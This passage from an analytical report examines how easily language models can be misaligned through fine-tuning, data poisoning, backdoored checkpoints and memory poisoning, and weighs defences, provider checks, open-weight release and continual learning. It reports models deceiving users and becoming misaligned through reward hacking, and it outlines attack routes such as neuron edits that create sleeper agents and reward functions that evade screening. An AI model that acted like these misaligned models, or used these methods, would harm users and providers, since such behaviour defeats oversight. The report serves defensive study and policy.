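Doubling the number of poisoned examples leaves *L* almost unchanged, while adding the same number of similar clean examples raises it about twentyfold. The reward-hacking experiment is further evidence that similarity matters. The misalignment rate was 15.7% with clean answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

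The regression formula can't reproduce the finding that Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The language experiments also used only two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Even so, the result undermines the common practice of screening examples one at a time, since a reviewer would find no German and nothing harmful in any single number list. Fine-tuning a test model on the suspicious lists alone would not reveal the problem either. The effect depends on the contrast between those lists and the rest of the data, so a developer has to test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of it. Removing marks that distinguish one data source from another may also help. When the researchers removed the names from every list, poisoned and clean, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings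 they tried. They have not tested removing subtler marks, such as templates used in only one source.

The smallest dose of poison that is enough to misalign a model depends on the clean data around it as well as on the model, so a comparison of how easily two models can be misaligned is fair only if both receive the same mixture.

### Bending the size trend or shifting its level

A defence can make every model harder to misalign without changing the trend. Suppose that the number of harmful examples needed falls with model size *N*, and that a defence multiplies this number by *m*:

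*D\** = *m* · *A* · *N*^(−*s*)

If *m* is the same at every size, the defence shifts the trend without changing its slope. For example, suppose *s* is 0.5 and the defence makes attacks take ten times as much effort. A model 100 times as large would then take as much effort to misalign as the small one did without the defence. To cancel the trend in this example, *m* would have to grow as *N*^0.5.

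Tamper-resistant training might do worse than a constant *m*. If larger models learn more from each harmful example, an attacker would need fewer steps to move them beyond the attacks rehearsed in training. But larger models might also learn more from the rehearsals. The main tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, because all their defended models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Filtering has a better chance of changing the trend in harm, because it could stop dangerous knowledge from growing with model size even if refusals became easier to remove. That depends on the filter catching enough of the dangerous material in a larger dataset. Alignment pretraining lowers the rate of misaligned choices before any attack, which looks more like a similar reduction at every model size than a change in the trend. The controlled tests of both methods used only models with 6.9 billion parameters,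 so they can't show how either effect varies with size.

The tests of inoculation and mixing included much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters, but they compared models from different developers and generations. In the insecure-code table, GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than the older GPT-4o in every row that used a trigger, so these treatments evidently did not remove the difference between the two generations.

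Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from their larger models. This is the clearest published case of a treatment working better in larger models, but theirs had at most 1.3 billion parameters. By contrast, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that survived post-training more often as models grew.

Some fixes carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop post-training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. The experiment measured how well the methods corrected existing faults, but it didn't test how much harmful training would bring them back.

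No published test of these defences seems to cover enough model sizes to show whether a defence bends the trend or only shifts it. An adequate test would apply the same defence to at least five sizes from one model family, spanning a hundredfold range, and find *D\** for each model with and without the defence. The ratio of the dose with the defence to the dose without it is *m*. If *m* rises with size, the defence is bending the trend in the defender's favour. If *m* falls, results from small models will overstate how well the defence works on larger ones.

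## What the forecast means for fine-tuning services, open weights and continual learning

A developer deciding who may fine-tune or download a model has to weigh how much harm a misaligned copy could do as well as how easily someone could make one. Take some invented numbers for a fine-tuning service. Ten people a year try to misalign the model, one attempt in ten gets past the provider's checks, and each success does $5 million of harm. The expected harm is:

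10 × 0.1 × $5 million = $5 million a year

The next model is just as hard to misalign, but a misaligned copy can do twice as much harm, so the expected harm rises from $5 million to $10 million. Suppose that vetting customers costs $3 million a year and halves the number of attempts. Vetting would have prevented $2.5 million of harm with the old model, which is less than it costs. It prevents $5 million with the new one, so the case for vetting is stronger even though susceptibility hasn't changed.

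The same reasoning doesn't automatically justify closing the service. If the new model is also twice as useful to honest customers, the benefits have grown along with the harm. Vetting and other restrictions with a roughly fixed cost become more worthwhile as models become more capable.

The cost to misalign affects the result by changing how many people try. Suppose that quadrupling the cost halves the number of attempts, so that attempts fall with the square root of the cost:

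| Cost to misalign the new model | Attempts a year | Expected harm | Harm that vetting prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old cost | 14.1 | $14.1 million | $7.1 million |
| Same as before | 10 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Twice the old cost | 7.1 | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Four times the old cost | 5 | $5.0 million | $2.5 million |

Vetting is worth its $3 million unless the new model costs more than about 2.8 times as much to misalign as the old one. Nobody knows the real figures, and the square-root assumption probably overstates how much small costs deter attackers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which 10 training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Raising that price to $2 would hardly deter an attacker.

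### Who controls the dose

How much the trend matters to a decision depends largely on who controls the number of harmful examples the model sees. Someone who plants text on web pages, or a contractor who writes a small part of a dataset, can supply only a limited number. Suppose a developer's filter lets 100 poisoned documents through and it takes 250 to misalign the current model. If the next model can be misaligned with only 80, the same filter lets through enough to misalign it. The developer therefore needs to know how many harmful examples it takes to misalign each model before deciding how strictly to filter.

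An attacker who runs the training can keep adding examples until the attack works. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of several thousand training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether collecting the harmful data is a bigger obstacle. A developer who releases open weights should assume that determined attackers will succeed, whether future models become easier or harder to misalign.

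Fine-tuning services fall in between, because the customer chooses the data but the provider can limit it, reject it or refuse to deploy the result. If models became easier to misalign, small amounts of bad data would be more dangerous, including data that an honest customer failed to check.

Testing each new release is worthwhile in any case, since the results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that susceptibility can change sharply between generations.

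### What customers can fine-tune in December 2026

OpenAI and Google do not appear to let ordinary customers fine-tune their strongest models. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

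OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the company found its newer models easier to misalign. The models on offer were already old. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, and no GPT-5 or GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October as the removal date for fine-tuned copies of the smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano.

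The closure will also make the forecast harder to check. Betley and colleagues used the service to find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Murphy and colleagues used fine-tuning access to compare generations of closed models. After January, outside researchers will need special access to repeat these experiments on OpenAI's models or run them on newer ones. If the company's next model is much easier or harder to misalign through fine-tuning, the public may find out only from OpenAI.

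Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available for supervised fine-tuning on 20 November 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which also cover models in the newer Gemini 4 series. Customers have had to wait for access before. In April 2026, one wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that Google did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. Two months later, another asked Google in *Allowlist request* for special permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Whatever its reason, the delay gives Google time to see how people misuse a model before letting them train it.

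Large companies can also still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to Tessl, a software company.

### Checks on the data and the finished model

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model for 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, violence, encouragement of self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If a model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed.

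These 13 categories don't include deceiving the user, agreeing with whatever the user believes or writing insecure code, all of which fine-tuning can cause. After narrow fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B misbehaved mostly by deceiving, so it could have passed a test limited to these categories. A backdoored model would also pass unless the testers happened to use its trigger. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

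According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may also block individual users after deployment if their activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious, and an organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access entirely.

Under rules published in March 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service stops a fine-tuning job if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity. Otherwise, it tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Screening the data catches obvious attacks with little computation, but it can't catch harm that arises only when innocent-looking examples are combined. Telling customers which categories of harmful content caused a failure helps honest ones correct their data, but it also helps attackers learn what to disguise.

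Google's general guide to fine-tuning describes the training methods but doesn't mention safety screening, which the company may cover elsewhere. One method, reinforcement learning fine-tuning, would be difficult to screen. The customer supplies prompts (Google suggests dozens to a few hundred) and up to 16 reward functions, which are programs or instructions that score the model's answers. The data need not contain any bad answers, because the model produces the answers itself and the rewards determine which ones it learns to repeat. A provider would have to examine the reward functions as well as the prompts, and some reward functions can run as custom code on a server that the customer sets up.

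Strict checks also inconvenience honest customers when they raise false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean training files as unsafe. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that one model had passed the safety test and a second, trained on the same data with the same settings, had failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. These are individual complaints, so they can't show how often the checks are wrong.

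### Saved copies for early stopping

To stop training before broad misalignment appears, a customer needs copies of the model saved partway through. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used a single epoch in its insecure-code experiment, so the only copy saved on OpenAI's schedule would have been the fully trained model.

The customer could instead split the data across several smaller jobs, since OpenAI lets a job start from a fine-tuned model. Testing the model after each job would give a rough version of early stopping, although restarting the training could change the outcome. Google saves copies of the model by epoch for supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI does, but lets customers choose the interval for reinforcement learning.

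### Withholding, vetting and testing

The table uses the earlier numbers to compare the three main options. Each entry is the cost of the measure plus the remaining harm, in millions of dollars. Suppose that withholding the new model from fine-tuning prevents all the harm but loses $12 million of benefits, and that vetting works as before. Testing every fine-tuned model costs $2 million a year, including false alarms. "Rising" means the new model costs half as much to misalign as the old one, and "falling" means it costs twice as much.

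| Measure | Rising susceptibility | Flat | Falling susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 14.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Withholding the model | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Vetting customers | 10.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Testing that catches 60% of misaligned models | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Testing that catches 20% | 13.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

The choice between withholding and doing nothing depends on the forecast, because withholding is better only if susceptibility rises. The forecast doesn't affect the choice between vetting and testing, because in every column the better test costs less than vetting and the weaker one costs more. With these numbers, the provider would learn more from measuring how many misaligned models its test catches than from forecasting the trend.

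If each success did ten times as much harm, withholding would instead lead to the smallest loss in all three columns, even compared with using vetting and the better test together.

Withholding also works less well if attackers can use another open-weight model instead. If half the harm reappeared this way, withholding would cost $19.1 million, $17 million and $15.5 million in the three columns, always more than doing nothing. This matters less when the withheld model is far more dangerous than anything people can download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so withholding may protect against the same capability for a year or less.

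According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gives verified organisations access to certain Claude models, including Opus 5, for cybersecurity work. A provider could require similar vetting for fine-tuning. But vetting would do little to prevent accidents, since a reputable company can unknowingly train a model on flawed data. Testing the finished model addresses both accidents and deliberate attacks, provided the test includes prompts that resemble the training data.

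A sensible policy might therefore start with testing, add vetting for the most capable models, and withhold a new model until its developer has measured how much bad data the model can tolerate. If newer models took less bad data to misalign, the developer could accept less unvetted data instead of closing the service.

### Why open-weight releases need worst-case tests

When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop distributing an open model but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

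Developers deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore have to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet. New methods can only make the released weights easier to misalign, because attackers can still use the old ones. Developers also have to choose their defences before release, and defences built into the weights have mostly eroded when attackers kept training the model.

Suppose a developer attacks its own model with the best method available, and the altered model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous capability where 80 would be unacceptable. If the developer releases the weights, and better training methods and tools add 10 points a year, the altered model will reach 80 in two years. A closed model with the same score would be less worrying, because the developer could withdraw it after one year. Before an open release, the developer therefore needs to know both the score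 and how fast it is likely to rise.

Casper and colleagues checked whether developers report such tests. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and examined the documents for each organisation's most popular model of that year, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after deliberate tampering.

Six of the ten developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a way of tracing modified copies. Some companies may have run tests they didn't report, and these results predate the open models released in 2026. Still, for nine of the ten models, people deciding whether to use the model had no published account from its developer of what a malicious user could turn it into.

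OpenAI's exception was a 2025 experiment in which Wallace and colleagues did to gpt-oss what a skilled attacker with plenty of computation might do after its release. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought misuse could be most serious. For biology, they used reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking challenges.

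The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It added at most a little to the biological capability already available from other open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This experiment is a better basis for a release decision than a count of the examples needed to remove refusals. It assumes that the attacker succeeds and measures the dangerous abilities the attacker gains, so its conclusion doesn't depend on whether models are becoming more susceptible. However, the training used 2025 methods, and the experiment didn't measure how likely a company is to misalign the model by accident.

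Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can also let risk build up gradually. A release that adds 5% to the dangerous capability already available may look harmless, but 14 such releases in a row would roughly double that capability. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed limit.

### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits that the calculation has to include. They let people adapt models without depending on a few companies and let researchers examine a model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a nearly frontier model. They also warn that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power.

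Most of the evidence about the forecast comes from open models. Bowen and colleagues could compare 24 of them because anyone could download and train them. Open weights will matter even more for measuring susceptibility as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

It is also uncertain how much extra harm open models cause. An attacker may be able to get the same help from a closed model through a clever prompt, or from an older open model. If so, releasing a new open model adds little harm, while its benefits to researchers and businesses are immediate.

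Developers can keep some of these benefits while reducing the risk of an irreversible mistake. One option is to offer a model through a monitored service first, then share its weights with a limited group of researchers, and only later release them to everyone. If testers find a serious problem in the first two stages, the developer can still change its plans. A staged release delays the benefits, so it makes most sense for models more capable than any existing open-weight model.

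If susceptibility is rising, the strongest reason for caution with open weights is accidental misalignment. Many people who fine-tune an open model will never test the result for safety. A determined attacker may find it almost as easy to supply 500 bad examples as 50, but a business that has 50 bad examples in its data by accident would misalign a model that needs only 50 and not one that needs 500.

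### Poisoned datasets and model checkpoints

Companies also take on risks from the datasets and models they download. In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's programs. This can do more harm than a bad answer because a coding agent acts on a real computer.

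An attacker who poisons a shared dataset controls only part of what the buyer trains on, so the attack would be more dangerous if future models were more susceptible. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to give a code model a working backdoor. That is 0.004% of the data, and a buyer who inspected 1,000 random samples would have only about a 4% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

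An attacker who supplies a whole checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like and test the result before publishing it. They may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until something triggers it. A forecast based on the number of poisoned examples does not apply to this attack, because it uses none.

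The same work offers some reassurance, since frontier agents could identify the unusual edits. More capable models may therefore help defenders inspect weights, even if those models are also more attractive targets. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. The company therefore developed a scanner that looks for signs of one in a model's weights and internal activity. According to AI News, the scanner cannot repair a model, so a buyer who gets a warning would usually have to discard the model. The scanner also needs the weights, so customers of a closed service have to rely on the provider to run it.

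Anyone can publish a modified version of an open model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned agents on public sites such as Hugging Face among those that may carry backdoors. A buyer can reduce the risk by downloading the model from its original developer, checking that the file matches the published one, and recording every dataset used afterwards. Scanning for backdoors matters more when several strangers have modified the model. These precautions take little enough effort to be worthwhile whether models' susceptibility to misalignment rises, falls or stays the same.

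### Cumulative doses in continual learning

In continual learning, a system updates its weights or lasting memory after release. These updates don't have to be automatic. For example, Google's continuous tuning lets customers further train a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a company could update its model every week with recent conversations or documents.

Repeated updates turn a small weekly dose into a large cumulative one. Suppose that *k* harmful examples get through the filter at each update and that the model keeps a fraction *ρ* of the earlier effect after each round of new training. The effective dose after *t* updates is:

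*d*(*t*) = *k* + *kρ* + *kρ*² + … + *kρ*^(*t* − 1) = *k*(1 − *ρ*^*t*)/(1 − *ρ*)

As the updates continue, the dose approaches *k*/(1 − *ρ*). The model stays safe if this limit is below the dose needed to misalign it. Otherwise the dose will eventually reach that threshold, even though no single update came close.

The table uses an illustrative rate of 10 harmful examples getting through each week. It shows how many weekly updates it takes to reach a threshold of 250 examples, and how many it takes if a newer model's threshold is half that.

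| Effect kept after each update | Threshold of 250 | Threshold of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 97% | 46 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 95% | Never | 20 weeks |

In the last row, a system that would have stayed safe indefinitely fails within five months if less harmful data is needed to misalign it. Continual learning is therefore one of the areas where the forecast matters most. The provider would have to know each new model's threshold before deciding how much unvetted data to use.

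The calculation simplifies a good deal. Adding up the doses fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the backdoors in their experiments faded slowly and unevenly under clean training, so assuming a constant weekly loss may be too optimistic over long periods. Harmful examples might also cancel one another out or teach unrelated things, whereas a coordinated attacker would make them all teach the same thing.

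A model can become more misaligned without an attacker. In the self-distillation experiment, Qwen3 models became more misaligned after repeated training on their own outputs. A company that trained its model on conversations with users would similarly be training it partly on its own answers. The experiment used a special cue word, so it can't show how fast an ordinary product would become misaligned.

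### Poisoned memories

Updating a stored memory is simpler than retraining, because the system only has to save text and add it to later prompts. Stored memory also lets the effect of a prompt attack outlast the conversation, which removes one of the main limits on such attacks. In what Microsoft calls AI memory poisoning, an outsider gets instructions or false facts into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this technique.

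The dose can again build up, because each session may add another entry. How the system presents a memory may matter as much as the number of entries. Bad advice affected Gemini 3.1 Pro much more when it appeared as an assistant's earlier behaviour, so a system that stores memories as reference material, with a note of each one's source, might be safer than one that replays old answers as examples to follow. This would be straightforward to test on a real memory system.

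A memory attack is easier to undo than a change to the weights. If the system records the source of every entry, the user or provider can delete the bad ones and leave the rest. Deletion doesn't help if the provider has already used the affected conversations to train the model.

### Retesting and rollback

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. Suppose a model initially gives misaligned answers 1% of the time and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator needs about 43,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 1.2% at the usual significance level. After ten updates the rate is 3%, and detecting the difference from the original takes only about 760 answers from each version. Providers should therefore keep the original model as a fixed reference and retest against it regularly.

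Some of the test questions should resemble the latest training material, while others should stay the same to allow a fair comparison over time.

If a test finds a problem, the provider can go back to an earlier copy of the model. With 64 saved copies, it can find the first bad one in six tests by checking the middle copy each time and ruling out half of those remaining. This works only if the test is reliable and the problem persists once it appears. The saved copies must also go back far enough. The three that OpenAI keeps from a fine-tuning job would not help with a problem that had been growing for 20 weeks.

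Rolling back to an earlier version discards everything useful the model has learned since. The provider also has to find and remove the bad data, or the next round of updates will bring the problem back. Users may already have acted on harmful answers, so the time between tests matters. If the provider tests every four weeks and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the problem, users are exposed for six weeks on average. The first test comes after an average of two weeks, and missed detections add another four. Weekly testing with the same detection rate cuts the average exposure to a week and a half.

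If susceptibility were rising, the provider would have reason to test more often and make smaller updates, because the model could cross the threshold sooner. If susceptibility were falling, the provider could test less often, but only after measuring the fall in its own model. In either case, it makes sense to keep the original weights and a record of the training data, because the provider can't undo the damage without them.
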